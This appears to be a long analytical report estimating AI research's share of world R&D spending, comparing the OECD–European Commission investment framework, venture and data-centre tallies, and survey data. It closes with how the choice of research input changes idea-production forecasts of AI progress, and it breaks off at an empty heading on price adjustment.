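The most careful framework for a broad count is one that the OECD and the European Commission released in September 2025. In *Advancing the measurement of investments in artificial intelligence*, Fonteneau, Mollins and colleagues (2025) treat AI as a general-purpose technology, one that changes most industries, as electricity did. They argue that such a technology is of little use without other investments. A hospital that wants AI to read its scans, for example, needs digital records, computers, staff who understand the results and a new way of organising the work. In their view, a count of research alone would miss most of what a country pays to benefit from AI.

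That is a good reason to use the total to measure how much an economy is committing to AI, but not to measure research spending. The framework lists research as a separate item, which makes up 13% of the total for the European Union.

### How the framework works

The method has two steps. The researchers take a country's total spending on an item, such as software, mostly from its national accounts, the statistics behind GDP. They then multiply that total by an estimate of the share that concerns AI:

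AI investment = sum over all items of (total spending on the item × AI's share of the item)

The totals are fairly reliable, but AI's share of them is not, because few companies report what they spend on AI. Fonteneau and colleagues estimate that share from indirect evidence, mainly patents. For instance, if 15% of software patents concern AI, they assume that about 15% of the software that companies buy is also related to AI.

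AI's share of a country's research investment is estimated by averaging its shares of the country's patents and scientific publications. In Germany these were 2.5% and 15.1%, for an average of 8.8%. Applying that average to about €123 billion of research investment gives an estimated €10.8 billion for AI research in 2023.

The results for the whole EU in 2023 are:

| Item | € billion | Share of total | How the framework estimates AI's share |
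|---|---|---|---|
| Pay of IT specialists | 101.3 | 39% | AI specialists among IT specialists |
| Software and databases | 67.0 | 26% | AI patents compared with IT patents |
| Research and development | 33.4 | 13% | Average of AI's shares of patents and publications |
| Organisation, brand and design | 22.9 | 9% | AI's share of all patents |
| Computer hardware | 15.3 | 6% | AI patents compared with IT patents |
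| Telecoms equipment | 13.1 | 5% | AI patents compared with IT patents |
| Corporate training | 3.7 | 1% | AI's share of all patents |
| Pay of university teachers | 0.3 | 0.1% | AI's share of degree programmes |
| Total | 257.0 | 100% | |

The private sector accounts for 73% of the total. Fonteneau and colleagues left investment in energy out of even this count, partly because including it would have required another layer of estimates.

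### How far to trust the results

The largest item has the weakest basis because the researchers had no national figures for AI specialists. They instead took the number of university places on courses with AI content and divided it by the number of graduates already working as IT specialists, which compares students with workers. By this measure, 57% of Romania's IT specialists work on AI, compared with 9% of France's.

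The items also overlap. National accounts usually value software that a company writes for itself at its production cost, which is largely programmers' pay. The framework counts both the software and the pay, so it can count the same salary twice. Fonteneau and colleagues justify this by arguing that AI is so new that building up skills and using them can both be investments.

Patent data make the estimates unreliable for small countries. Lithuania had a third more AI patents than IT patents, which is possible because the two categories are defined differently. As a result, the framework's estimate of its investment in AI software is €1.7 billion, more than the €1.3 billion it invested in software of all kinds. Slovenia had no AI patents and no recorded AI specialists, so its total is only €69 million.

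The published range for the EU, €220–294 billion, doesn't capture the uncertainty about research. If Fonteneau and colleagues had used only patents, their estimate of German AI research spending would be about €3 billion, compared with nearly €19 billion if they had used only publications. Yet the range for research is only about 2% either way, judging by Slovenia, where research is almost all of the total. They also tried different AI shares, which lowered the EU total by 6%, but they didn't change the shares for research.

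The total seems to depend more on definitions than on growth. An earlier Commission estimate, also built from national accounts, put AI investment in the EU at €12.7–16 billion in 2020. Growth alone could not plausibly have raised it to €257 billion by 2023. The OECD uses the newer figure in *What gets measured gets managed* to argue that the EU had "largely met" its target of €20 billion a year by 2030. If the newer figure is right, investment was almost thirteen times the target, so whoever set the target must have had a much narrower measure in mind.

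### Results by country

Germany had the largest total in the EU, €59.2 billion, followed by France with €44.1 billion, the Netherlands with €24.3 billion and Italy with €21.2 billion. Research made up 18% of Germany's total and 9% of France's.

In Ireland, research made up half of AI investment, €4.3 billion out of €8.6 billion. That implies about €52 billion of Irish research investment on all subjects, which is far too much for a country of five million people. The figure is probably so high because national accounts record research as an asset, and multinational companies hold a lot of intellectual property in Ireland. The framework's research figures can therefore include research that a company bought from abroad.

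For countries outside the EU, the framework covers only research, software and equipment. The figures are for 2023, in billions of euros:

| Country | AI research | AI software, hardware and telecoms equipment |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 89.8 | 224.1 |
| European Union | 33.4 | 95.4 |
| Japan | 10.5 | incomplete |
| United Kingdom | 5.0 | 22.8 |
| Canada | 2.6 | 21.8 |

The American research figure can be checked against the US business survey. The framework assigns 74% of that figure to the private sector, or about $72 billion at the average 2023 exchange rate. The survey found $64.8 billion, about a tenth less. The framework's AI shares are rough, so it is probably partly luck that the two figures are this close.

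The public part, about $25 billion, doesn't match nearly as well, since federal agencies reported $3.2 billion of AI research that year. The framework's public sector includes education and health care as well as government, and publications that merely use AI probably raise its AI share.

The framework also seems to miss recent growth. Its estimate of AI research in the EU rose only 12.7% between 2019 and 2023, while the American survey figure tripled between 2020 and 2023. European companies may have been slower to move into AI, but the latest patents the framework uses are from 2021, before ChatGPT was released. The OECD plans to update the estimates for 2024 and 2025, according to *Measuring AI investment*.

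### Venture funding, takeovers and announced data centres

Other headline figures track money going into AI companies. The best known comes from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly collection of AI statistics. It puts global corporate investment in AI at $581.7 billion in 2025, up 130% from 2024. Private investment, such as venture capital, accounts for $344.7 billion of this and mergers and acquisitions for $214.4 billion. Minority stakes and share offerings make up the rest.

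Companies may spend private investment on anything, not only research. The *Frascati Manual* treats venture capital as one source of a company's own funds and counts research only when somebody carries it out. For example, OpenAI raised $40 billion in a single round in March 2025, but its research expense for 2025 was $19.2 billion. Stanford HAI breaks private investment down by area, but the largest area, "AI infrastructure/models/research/governance", with $143.2 billion, is too broad to give a figure for research.

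Takeovers are even further from research spending, because they mostly change who owns a company. When OpenAI bought the hardware start-up io for $6.5 billion, the payment went to io's owners. Some deals are harder to classify, such as Google's agreement to pay $2.4 billion in licence fees for technology from Windsurf, a start-up whose key staff it also hired. Under the manual, a long-term licence that a company uses in its research counts as capital spending on research, so part of Google's payment might qualify.

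A narrower series comes from CSET, the Georgetown University centre that estimated China's public spending on AI research. Our World in Data's *Annual private investment in artificial intelligence* (2025) publishes it, adjusted for American consumer prices because there is no price index for AI. CSET identifies AI companies by keywords and industry tags, and when a deal's value is undisclosed, it uses the median value of similar deals. The series covers only private markets, so it leaves out listed companies such as Alphabet, along with corporate research, public funding and data centres. It is also too broad a measure of research, because it includes start-ups' other spending, such as marketing.

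Figures from data centre announcements are the least reliable, because they describe planned spending. In January 2025, OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and the investment company MGX announced Stargate, a project to spend between $100 billion and $500 billion on American data centres by 2029. That September, OpenAI signed a $300 billion contract with Oracle for computing over five years from 2027. The contract supplies computing for Stargate, so adding the two figures would count some data centres twice.

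Even the money that companies have already spent on AI chips is mostly not for research. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reports a world total of more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. Epoch AI's central estimates for five leading developers at the end of 2025 add up to 6.1 million, or about 41% of that total. Epoch thinks OpenAI split its computing roughly evenly between research and serving users in 2025, though its payments to Microsoft suggest that 64% was for research. If all five developers used 50–64% of their computing for research, that research took up about 20–26% of the world's AI computing. Research elsewhere would add to this, but probably not enough to reach half.

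### Whether research equipment counts

Some chips and buildings really are for research, and there the dispute is about when to count them.

The *Frascati Manual* counts the full price of a purchase instead of depreciation because, in the OECD's view, statisticians can trace a purchase but have to estimate the cost of owning something. As a result, a company that pays for a new laboratory has research spending that year even if it does nothing else, and using the building adds nothing in later years. If the company sells the building, statisticians make no correction.

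The US business survey does the reverse, counting depreciation instead of capital spending. Switching would raise the official total for 2023 by less than 2%. NCSES's *Business R&D Performance in the United States Increases to $722 Billion* puts all capital spending by companies doing or funding research at $910 billion, of which the companies assigned $38 billion, or 4%, to research. That $38 billion would replace $26.6 billion of depreciation.

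The 4% figure is harder to believe for AI than for other research. The information industry, which includes many of the companies building data centres, reported $7.8 billion of capital spending for research, less than the $8.2 billion drug companies reported. Technology companies may have counted nearly all their data centres as infrastructure for customers, even where their own researchers used some of the chips. If the true share for all companies had been 10%, capital spending on research would have been $91 billion, and following the manual would have raised the official total by 9%.

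Companies can also count too much as research. The manual warns that they may be tempted to include all the construction costs of very large assets that are the first of their kind, when only the part specifically identified as being for research should count. The cost of a new data centre therefore doesn't count as research spending just because the data centre is larger than any built before.

Timing matters most when spending grows quickly. Suppose a company doubles its purchases of research chips every year and spreads the cost of each purchase over five years. Its depreciation in the latest year is 39% of what it spent on chips that year, so the manual's figure for its equipment is 2.6 times the American one. If it stops buying, the manual's figure falls to zero, while depreciation the next year is almost unchanged. AI developers are much closer to doubling their purchases every year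 than most companies are. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, although spending has probably grown more slowly because each unit of computing gets cheaper.

In principle, it is better to count purchases in full when calculating AI's share of the world total, because most countries follow the manual and count them that way. But the US part of the total includes depreciation for businesses, so no single rule matches all of it.

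### Following one set of chips

The same chips can appear in the accounts of several companies, which makes double counting easy. Suppose that in one year:

- A chip designer spends $1.5 billion on its own research.
- A cloud company buys $10 billion of the designer's chips, which will last five years.
- An AI developer rents all of them for $3 billion a year. It uses 60% of the computing for research and 40% to serve customers.
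- Investors give the developer $3 billion to pay the rent.

The table shows what counts, in billions of dollars:

| Payment | *Frascati Manual* and US survey | Adding up everything |
|---|---|---|
| Chip designer's research | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Cloud company's purchase of chips | 0 | 10.0 |
| Developer's rent for research | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Developer's rent for serving customers | 0 | 1.2 |
| Investors' money | 0 | 3.0 |
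| Total | 3.3 | 17.5 |

Under the official rules, neither the cloud company's purchase of the chips nor their depreciation is research spending, because the company bought them to rent out. The developer's rent does count, because the developer did the research and rent for research equipment is an ordinary running cost. The manual treats government laboratories that charge outside users the same way. The users report the charges as research spending, and the laboratory leaves out the running costs that those charges cover.

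The companies' research expenses would also add up to $3.3 billion. Core AI research would account for $1.8 billion of that, because the designer's work is on chips.

The larger total counts the same chips three times: when investors fund the developer, when the developer rents the chips, and when the cloud company buys them. Nobody publishes exactly this total, but adding Stanford HAI's investment figure to cloud companies' capital spending counts some chips twice.

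A little double counting remains even under the official rules. The designer sets its prices high enough to recover the cost of earlier research, so some of that cost reaches the developer through the rent. Statisticians accept this for all research equipment and supplies, such as microscopes and chemicals.

The official rules give different answers if the developer buys the chips itself and still uses 60% of them for research:

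| | First year | Each of the next four years | Five-year total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rents the chips, either rule | 1.8 | 1.8 | 9.0 |
| Owns the chips, *Frascati Manual* | 6.0 | 0 | 6.0 |
| Owns the chips, US survey | 1.2 | 1.2 | 6.0 |

The rent comes to more because it also covers the cloud company's electricity, staff and profit. An owner would report its own electricity and staff separately. A developer that switches from renting to owning could therefore report more than three times as much research spending under the manual in the first year, then almost nothing for computing, while doing the same research. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips, so for now this affects them less than Google or Meta.

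### What the 2025 national accounts change

The System of National Accounts is the international rulebook for measuring GDP. The UN Statistical Commission adopted a new edition in March 2025, the first to include AI. It treats AI as an intellectual property product, a category of assets that already included software and research.

The expert guidance behind the change defines AI as a computer program "capable of recognition, reasoning, communication, and prediction" that emulates these abilities in humans. It recommends that countries report AI systems as a separate line within software. Data also become an asset, in the same class as databases. The cost of producing a training dataset counts towards that class, not towards the value of the AI system. Regular payments for data services count as running costs.

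This should eventually produce official figures for investment in AI systems, but they won't measure spending on AI research. They will leave out training data, some of which counts as research spending under the *Frascati Manual*. They could also include ordinary programming that doesn't meet the manual's criteria for research. And because research and software are separate assets, statisticians will have to decide whether to count the cost of training a model as research or as software.

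National accounts count depreciation of research equipment as a cost of research, as the US survey does, but they also add an estimate of what the money invested in the equipment could have earned elsewhere. If that return were 5% a year, $10 billion of chips used only for research would add $2.5 billion to the cost of research in the first year, compared with $2 billion in the US survey.

When companies build AI systems for themselves, statisticians will value the systems at what they cost to build plus a mark-up. Fonteneau and colleagues expect this to give low figures, since a successful model can be worth far more than it cost to make. They expect the first national estimates by 2029 or 2030, with tentative ones from some countries before then.

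## The share of world research spending under each way of counting

AI research was probably about 4.5% of the world's research spending in 2023. That estimate starts from the US business survey, the only large source that uses the same definition of research for its AI figure and its total. American businesses did $64.8 billion of AI research that year, and NCSES puts all US research, including universities and government laboratories, at $937.2 billion. AI research by businesses was therefore 6.9% of all US research spending.

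Calculating a world share from there requires a world total in 2023 prices and an assumption about how much AI research other countries do. The assumption affects the result far more than the world total does.

### The lowest possible figure for 2023

A rough estimate of AI's share is 2.2%, which is $64.8 billion divided by about $3 trillion. The $3 trillion is the rounded figure in the title of WIPO's *Against All Odds, Global R&D Has Grown Close to USD 3 Trillion*, which covers 2023. WIPO's latest estimate for that year is $2.78 trillion, but it is in 2015 prices, so it isn't directly comparable with an AI figure in 2023 dollars.

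A matching total can be worked out from the 2024 one:

1. The OECD (2026) estimates world research spending in 2024 at $3.8 trillion, in purchasing-power dollars at 2024 prices.
2. World research grew 3.2% after inflation in 2024, according to the figures of Bonaglia and colleagues.
3. The prices that NCSES uses to adjust US research spending rose about 2.5% that year.
4. Dividing $3.8 trillion by 1.032 and by 1.025 gives $3.59 trillion for 2023.

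On that total, American business AI research was 1.8% of world research spending. This is a floor, because it leaves out all AI research done outside the United States, including by American companies, which spent another $137 billion on research they carried out abroad. If AI made up 9.8% of that spending, as it did of the research they paid for at home, including it would add $13 billion and raise the floor to 2.2%.

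At market exchange rates, the world total for 2023 would be about $2.9 trillion and the original floor would again be 2.2%, so the quick calculation gives a defensible answer, though only by coincidence.

### How much AI research other countries do

The United States did about 26% of the world's research in 2023. ITIF's *China Overtakes the United States in R&D Investment* (2026) agrees that its share was below 30%. The world share is then:

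World AI share = 6.9% × (0.26 + 0.74 × *r*)

Here *r* is AI's share of research in the rest of the world divided by its share in the United States. If *r* is zero, AI's share of world research spending is the 1.8% floor. It rises to 4.4% if other countries put half the share of their research into AI that the United States does, and to 6.9% if they put in the same share.

**China** matters most, because it does slightly more research than the United States on the purchasing-power measure. 国家统计局's *2025年全国科技经费投入统计公报* (2026), the yearly bulletin of China's statistics bureau, puts companies' share of that research at 77.4% in 2025, almost exactly the American figure. But the industries differ. Among the world's largest research spenders, Long counts 149 software companies in the United States and 56 in China, where another 82 are in electronics and electrical equipment.

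Chinese software companies spent $36 billion on research in 2024, about 7% of China's total at market exchange rates. The equivalent share for American software companies is about 30%, though they did some of that research abroad. In 2023, American software companies put 20% of their research spending into AI, and other American companies put in 5%. If Chinese companies did the same, AI would make up 4.9% of China's research spending, or 0.7 times the US share.

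That estimate is probably too high. The American companies outside the information industry include chip designers and computer-services firms, which raise the 5%. The estimate also assumes that Chinese companies reacted to ChatGPT as quickly as American ones. Half the US share seems safer, although 0.7 of it is quite possible.

**The European Union** has the most conflicting evidence. The framework that Fonteneau and colleagues built for the OECD and the European Commission implies that AI was roughly 9% of EU research and 10% of American research in 2023, which would make *r* almost 0.9. But it estimates those shares from patents and papers, and its latest patents are from 2021. Industry data suggest a much bigger gap. Software companies based outside the United States and China spent only about $37 billion on research in 2024. Even if all of them were in the EU, their spending would be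 less than a tenth of EU research. Europe's large research industries include cars, drugs and machinery. In the United States, those industries put 0.2–4.4% of their research spending into AI in 2022. Half the US share is a reasonable compromise, and American-owned laboratories in Europe are one reason not to go lower.

**Japan** has a similar mix of industries, so the same assumption suits it. The private sector pays for 79% of its research, according to Bonaglia and colleagues, so a lack of business funding would not explain a low AI share. The framework's figure for Japan, about 8% of research, is again higher than half the US share would imply.

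South Korea is the exception. Samsung Electronics had one of the three fastest-growing research budgets among the 60 companies in the OECD's tracker in early 2026, according to Gibson. EconoTimes notes that economists at the St. Louis Fed treat research on AI chips as research that companies can report as AI. American chipmakers classed 10.4% of their research as AI in 2022. A Korean survey that used the American question might well produce the same share as the American survey, but a count of core AI research would produce a far lower one.

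Half is only a guess for the remaining countries. They range from Britain and Israel, which may be close to the US share, to India, where the private sector pays for less than 40% of research.

The table combines these assumptions. The weights for Japan and Korea come from IT之家's *日本文部科学省：中国企业与大学2024年研发经费超越美国，跃居全球第一* (2026), a Chinese news report on the Japanese science ministry's yearly indicators.

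| Economy | Share of world research, 2024 | AI's share of research, relative to the US | Contribution to the world AI share, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 26.6% | 1 | 1.84 |
| China | 27.1% | 0.5 | 0.94 |
| European Union | 15.9% | 0.5 | 0.55 |
| Japan | 6.2% | 0.5 | 0.21 |
| South Korea | 4.3% | 1 | 0.30 |
| All others | 19.9% | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| World | 100% | | 4.5 |

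Using 0.7 for China would raise the result to 4.9%. Including public AI research would raise it further, since the 6.9% covers only businesses. If all governments together spent five times as much on AI research as US federal agencies do, that would add at most half a percentage point, and less after subtracting the public money that companies have already reported.

The Japanese figures also show how easily currency conversion can distort the denominator. The ministry puts China's research spending at 97.1 trillion yen, evidently using purchasing-power rates, since it gives China the same 2% lead over the United States as the OECD does. IT之家 converts the yen into yuan at the market rate and gets 4.15 trillion. Mixing the two rates makes this 14% higher than the 3.63 trillion yuan that China's statistics bureau reports for that year.

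### The five ways side by side

An asterisk marks a figure that is extrapolated or rests on an assumption about countries or companies without data.

| What the numerator counts | Year | Numerator | World total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public budgets: US federal AI research | 2024 | $3.9 billion | $3.8 trillion | 0.1% |
| Research compute: OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | $3.8 trillion | 0.1% |
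| Research compute: OpenAI and Anthropic | 2025 | $14.7 billion | $4.0 trillion* | 0.4% |
| Research compute: upper estimate for five frontier developers | 2025 | $35–50 billion* | $4.0 trillion* | 0.9–1.2% |
| Company survey: US businesses only | 2023 | $64.8 billion | $3.59 trillion* | 1.8% |
| Company survey, extended to the world | 2023 | $162 billion* | $3.59 trillion* | 4.5% |
| Company accounts: all research by software companies | 2024 | $375 billion | $3.8 trillion | 9.9% |
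| Company accounts: all research by software and hardware companies | 2024 | $705 billion | $3.8 trillion | 19% |
| Broad tally: corporate investment in AI | 2025 | $582 billion | $4.0 trillion* | 14%, but not a share of research |

Counting only public budgets gives AI a tiny share because companies pay for most AI research. Counting only frontier developers' research compute gives a small share because it leaves out their researchers' pay and everyone else's work. OpenAI's total research expense in 2025 was $19.2 billion, nearly 0.5% of world research spending and more than the two companies' research compute in the table. The research compute measure is most useful for showing change. The two companies' research compute should reach about $51 billion in 2026, or 1.2% of an extrapolated world total of $4.3 trillion.

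Counting all research by software companies as AI gives a rough upper limit of 9.9% of world research spending, or 19% if hardware companies are included. The $705 billion comes from the EU scoreboard, which assigned 46.9% of the research spending by its 2,000 companies to software and computer hardware. The true share could be higher than either limit because banks and carmakers do AI research too, but their AI spending would have to be implausibly large to exceed the non-AI research these limits include, such as work on phones, memory chips and payroll software.

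The accounts also allow a rough check on the 4.5%. If software companies put 20% of their research spending into AI, as the American information industry did in 2023, they spent $75 billion on it in 2024. That industry did about 56% of American business AI research, assuming its research budget stayed at its 2022 level. If software companies did the same share of AI research worldwide, the world total would be about $134 billion, or 3.5% of all research spending. This is probably low because software is a smaller part of business research outside the United States, so other industries probably do a larger share of the AI research there, and because the accounts convert Chinese spending at market exchange rates.

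The broad tally doesn't give a share of research, because most of the spending it counts isn't research. Its ratio to total research spending could therefore exceed 100%. In the EU, total AI investment in 2023 was €257 billion under the OECD and Commission framework, equal to about two-thirds of all EU research spending.

The framework's research item is more useful. For the United States, the EU, Japan, Britain and Canada, it totals €141 billion in 2023, or about $153 billion. That is 4.3% of world research spending, before counting China or South Korea. Including those two countries would give a higher figure than the survey does, probably because the framework relies partly on scientific papers, many of which only use AI.

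### Bringing the estimate to 2025 and 2026

AI's share has almost certainly risen since 2023. In *Is Optimism for Artificial Intelligence Boosting Investment?*, Kalyani and Li (2026), of the San Francisco Fed, find that growth in listed American companies' research and capital spending came entirely from the largest companies that were positive about AI. They judge how positive companies were from what executives told investors, which doesn't show that the extra research was on AI, but much of it very likely was.

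The world total has grown much more slowly. WIPO estimates that it grew 3.3% in real terms in 2025, and adding 2.5% for inflation brings it to about $4.0 trillion. China's research spending rose 8.2% that year. According to Gibson, government research budgets across the OECD fell below their 2020 level after inflation, with cuts of 7.8% in the United States and 3.7% in Japan. In 2026, faster growth at the 60 companies in the OECD's tracker will probably add about 1.5 percentage points to world growth, which would bring the total to $4.3 trillion.

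No survey figure for American AI research exists yet for these years, so it has to be built from parts:

- In 2024 it was somewhere between $69 billion and $87 billion, depending on whether AI's share of business research rose.
- OpenAI and Anthropic accounted for about $9 billion of that. Their known research spending was about $23 billion in 2025, and their research compute should be about $51 billion in 2026.
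- Other companies' AI research is assumed to grow as fast as all research by the software companies in the tracker, which was close to 15% after inflation in 2025 and 23% in the first half of 2026.

The low estimates below also assume that the rest of the world still contributes 2.7 percentage points, as in 2023, while the high estimates assume that its AI research grows as fast as America's. All figures after 2023 are extrapolated, except the world total for 2024.

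| Year | US business AI research | World total | US part alone | World AI share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $64.8 billion | $3.59 trillion | 1.8% | 4.5% |
| 2024 | $69–87 billion | $3.8 trillion | 1.8–2.3% | 4.5–5.6% |
| 2025 | $94–115 billion | $4.0 trillion | 2.3–2.9% | 5–7% |
| 2026 | $140–167 billion | $4.3 trillion | 3.3–3.9% | 6–10% |

The top of the 2026 range is hard to believe because it would require other countries to do about $244 billion of AI research in purchasing-power dollars. Software companies based outside the United States spent only $73 billion on research of every kind in 2024, and neither growth since then nor the difference between exchange rates is large enough to make up the shortfall. About 6% for 2025 and 7% for 2026 seem more likely.

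On the other hand, the American figures for 2026 are probably too low. For OpenAI and Anthropic, they include only computing, while OpenAI's other research costs were $8.6 billion in 2025. They also assume that companies such as Google and Meta haven't moved any more of their research towards AI since 2024, which can't be right. Correcting these figures could easily add half a percentage point to AI's share.

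If relabelling inflated the 2023 survey figure, most of these shares would be too high, but the growth at OpenAI and Anthropic would be unaffected. Their spending on research compute alone rises by more than $36 billion between 2025 and 2026, equal to 0.8% of the world total.

### Published figures

There seems to be no credible published estimate of AI's share of world research spending to compare with these results. The closest figures cover American businesses.

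The best-known figure, the St. Louis Fed's 9% for 2023, is easily mistaken for a world share. Nine percent of world research spending that year would have been $323 billion. After subtracting the American $64.8 billion, other countries would have had to put 9.7% of their research spending into AI, well above the US figure of 6.9%. That is very unlikely, given how much of the world's software research American companies do.

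NSF reports that American businesses spent $37 billion on AI research in 2022, which was 5% of US business research spending and 4.1% of all US research spending. Any share based on business research alone needs the same correction, because the denominator leaves out universities and government laboratories, which spend little on AI research.

### Checking against papers, patents and researchers

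Papers, patents and staff numbers cover more countries than the surveys. They are most useful for checking the direction of change and whether the rest of the world is weighted too heavily in the 4.5% figure.

Publication counts support giving it a good deal of weight. *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (2025), which divides credit for joint papers between countries, finds that the combined US and EU share of AI publications has fallen from over 57%. Draux's *Research on artificial intelligence*, an analysis for the data company Digital Science, finds that China's AI papers rose from around 13,000 in 2012 to nearly 60,000 in 2023, and India's from under 4,000 to over 17,000.

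The number of AI papers is a poor measure of spending, because universities publish most of them, while companies pay for most AI research and have good reasons to keep the results to themselves. China's lead in papers therefore doesn't show that it spends more on AI research than the United States.

Draux found that the number of AI grants rose 58.3% between 2012 and 2020, against 55.8% for all fields, so AI's share of grants hardly changed. By contrast, the OECD's Fundstat project found that AI funding grew about 15% a year from 2008 to 2018. Draux counted grants rather than their value, and used a definition of AI that included computational chemistry and cognitive psychology, which were already well established. Both counts end before ChatGPT's release, so neither is much use for measuring the recent rise.

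Japan's AI grants rose 72% to 6,465, and America's rose 12% to 11,467. Japan has more than half as many AI grants as the United States, although it does less than a quarter as much research. This is some evidence that half the US share is too low for Japan, at least for public research.

Patent and publication counts give very different shares for AI. The estimate of 4.5% for world spending lies between AI's shares of German patents (2.5%) and German publications (15.1%), but that range is so wide that almost any other plausible estimate would too. Patent counts miss methods that developers keep secret, and they also depend on which technologies are classed as AI. The National Science Board links technologies to patent classes through a taxonomy that it expanded for its 2026 report, so a count could change without any new patents.

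Counting researchers would avoid some of these problems, but no country seems to publish a total for AI researchers that matches its spending figures. NCSES's *Business R&D Performance in the United States Increases to $722 Billion* reports that American businesses had 2.1 million research employees in 2023, so spending averaged about $340,000 per employee, including equipment and overheads. At that average, $64.8 billion would pay for about 190,000 people working on AI, or 9% of the total. If AI research costs twice as much per person because of its chips, the same money would pay for 95,000 people, or 4.5%. A headcount would then understate AI's share of spending, and by more each year as computing takes up more of the budget.

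Counting workers instead of spending would also give China much more weight. China spent 487,000 yuan on research per full-time research worker in 2025, according to its National Bureau of Statistics, or about $139,000 at the OECD's latest purchasing-power rate. American businesses spent about $360,000 per full-time worker in 2023. The Chinese figure implies about 8.1 million full-time workers. A worldwide headcount would be largely a count of Chinese researchers, and nobody knows how many of them work on AI.

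### Which choices change the answer most

The approximate effects, in percentage points of world research spending, are:

1. Counting all research by software and hardware companies as AI adds 14 points in 2024, compared with an estimate of about 5%.
2. Counting corporate investment in AI instead of research adds 8 points in 2025.
3. Counting only the research compute of OpenAI and Anthropic removes between 5 and 6 points in 2025.
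4. The assumption about other countries moves the 2023 figure by 5 points, from 1.8% if they do no AI research to 6.9% if they match the US share.
5. Including all public research that uses AI could add up to 4 points. This applies to all public and university research the gap at the US National Institutes of Health, where a language model classed 18% of the money as AI and the agency itself reported 3.5%. The true effect is probably smaller, because the model counted too much and most fields use AI less than medical research does.
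6. Moving from 2023 to 2026 adds 2 or 3 points.
7. Errors in the US survey could remove 1 point, if AI research in 2023 was really $50 billion.
8. Using market exchange rates adds 0.4 points to the American floor but only about 0.2 to the world estimate.

The first three come from measuring something other than AI research, so choosing the right numerator removes them, but existing data can't settle the assumption about other countries. That assumption affects the estimate about five times as much as the possible errors in the American survey.

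The exchange rate has little effect on the world estimate. Market rates reduce the denominator, but they also reduce Chinese and European AI research spending in the numerator, and the two effects nearly cancel out. They make a real difference only to the American lower bound, because its numerator is already in dollars.

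## What the choice of measure does to forecasts of AI progress

Many forecasts treat AI progress as the result of research effort, so they depend on how fast that effort has been growing. The growth rate usually matters more than the level. Most of these models give the same forecast whether AI takes 4% or 8% of the world's research spending, as long as the growth rate is the same and spending hasn't reached a limit. But different ways of counting give different growth rates as well as different levels, and the difference in growth rates can change a forecast of runaway progress into one of a slowdown.

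### The research production equation

The usual starting point is an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 to explain growth in whole economies. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, apply it to software:

growth rate of *A* = constant × *A*^(−*b*) × *R*^*l*

*A* is the level of technology. For AI, it usually means software efficiency, so if *A* doubles, a developer can get the same performance with half the computing power. *R* is the research input.

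The exponent *l* describes how much the growth rate rises when more research is done at once. If *l* is 1, doubling the research doubles the growth rate. It is probably below 1, because researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent *b* describes how much harder new ideas become to find as *A* grows. If *b* is 1, each doubling of *A* halves the growth rate that the same research effort produces.

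It is hard to measure *l* and *b* separately, but there is a shortcut to their ratio:

1. Suppose *A* and *R* have both grown at steady rates for a long time.
2. The left side of the equation is then constant, so the right side must be too.
3. On the right, *A*^(−*b*) shrinks at *b* times the growth rate of *A*, while *R*^*l* grows at *l* times the growth rate of *R*.
4. These must cancel out, so *l*/*b* = growth rate of *A* ÷ growth rate of *R*.

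Economists call this ratio the returns to research. The growth rates have to be continuous, meaning the natural logarithms of the yearly multiples, so tripling every year is a rate of 1.10, not 200%.

The ratio *l*/*b* matters most if AI takes over the research. With a fixed number of chips, the amount of research AI can do rises in proportion to software efficiency, so *R* becomes proportional to *A*. The growth rate of *A* is then proportional to *A*^(*l*−*b*). If *l*/*b* is above 1, every improvement raises the growth rate, so progress keeps speeding up. If it is below 1, the difficulty of finding ideas grows faster than AI's research capacity, and progress slows.

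### Different inputs, opposite forecasts

Suppose software efficiency triples every year. That is a little faster than the doubling every nine months that Erdil and colleagues cite for computer vision from 2012 to 2022. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, find that the price of a given benchmark score has been falling by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. But prices also fall when chips get cheaper or sellers accept lower profits, so a tripling from better software alone is plausible.

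Dividing 1.10 by the growth rates of different research inputs gives very different returns:

| Research input | Period | Yearly growth | Returns to research |
|---|---|---|---|
| All research by large software companies, after inflation | 2025 | 1.15-fold | 7.9 |
| AI research in the US business survey | 2020–2023 | 1.46-fold | 2.9 |
| OpenAI's research expense | 2024–2025 | 2.5-fold | 1.2 |
| Research compute at OpenAI and Anthropic | 2025–2026, partly forecast | 3.5-fold | 0.9 |
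| Anthropic's computing bill | since 2023 | 4-fold | 0.8 |

A forecaster who used the US survey would conclude that progress will keep accelerating once AI does the research, while one who used Anthropic's computing bill would conclude that it won't.

The difference appears within the first few doublings. Suppose *l* is 1, the number of chips is fixed, and AI starts out doing exactly as much research as people did before. With returns of 2.9, the first three doublings of software efficiency take about 6, 4 and 2.5 months, and the equation gives infinite efficiency after 17 months. That is impossible, so the equation must stop holding before then, but efficiency could rise a lot first. With returns of 0.8, the same three doublings take about 8, 10 and 12 months.

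The choice of output measure matters too. If *A* were the price measure used by Gundlach and colleagues, even measuring input by Anthropic's computing bill would give returns of 1.2 to 1.7.

### Why neither input is right as it stands

Anthropic's bill covers too little, while the survey covers too much because it includes AI research at banks and makers of farm machinery, which probably does little for the efficiency of frontier models. The survey also includes any existing research that companies relabelled as AI, which would make research input seem to grow faster than it did and the returns seem lower than they are.

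Anthropic's bill has grown so fast partly because it was small in 2023. The company could learn from other developers' published research and hire people they had trained, which its bill doesn't include. Erdil and colleagues warn that in a new field, narrow measures can grow far faster than broad ones because they start from a lower base. A better input would cover all research that improves frontier models, wherever it happens, but nobody has such a series.

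Anthropic's bill also includes the cost of serving customers, but taking this out doesn't help much. Its research compute seems likely to grow from $4.1 billion in 2025 to about $19 billion in 2026, which would put the returns at 0.7. The two figures may define serving differently, however.

The timing is also wrong. The survey figures stop in 2023, roughly when Anthropic's begin. The shortcut also requires long periods of steady growth, and a company whose computing bill quadruples every year is very far from a steady state.

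### Adjusting for prices

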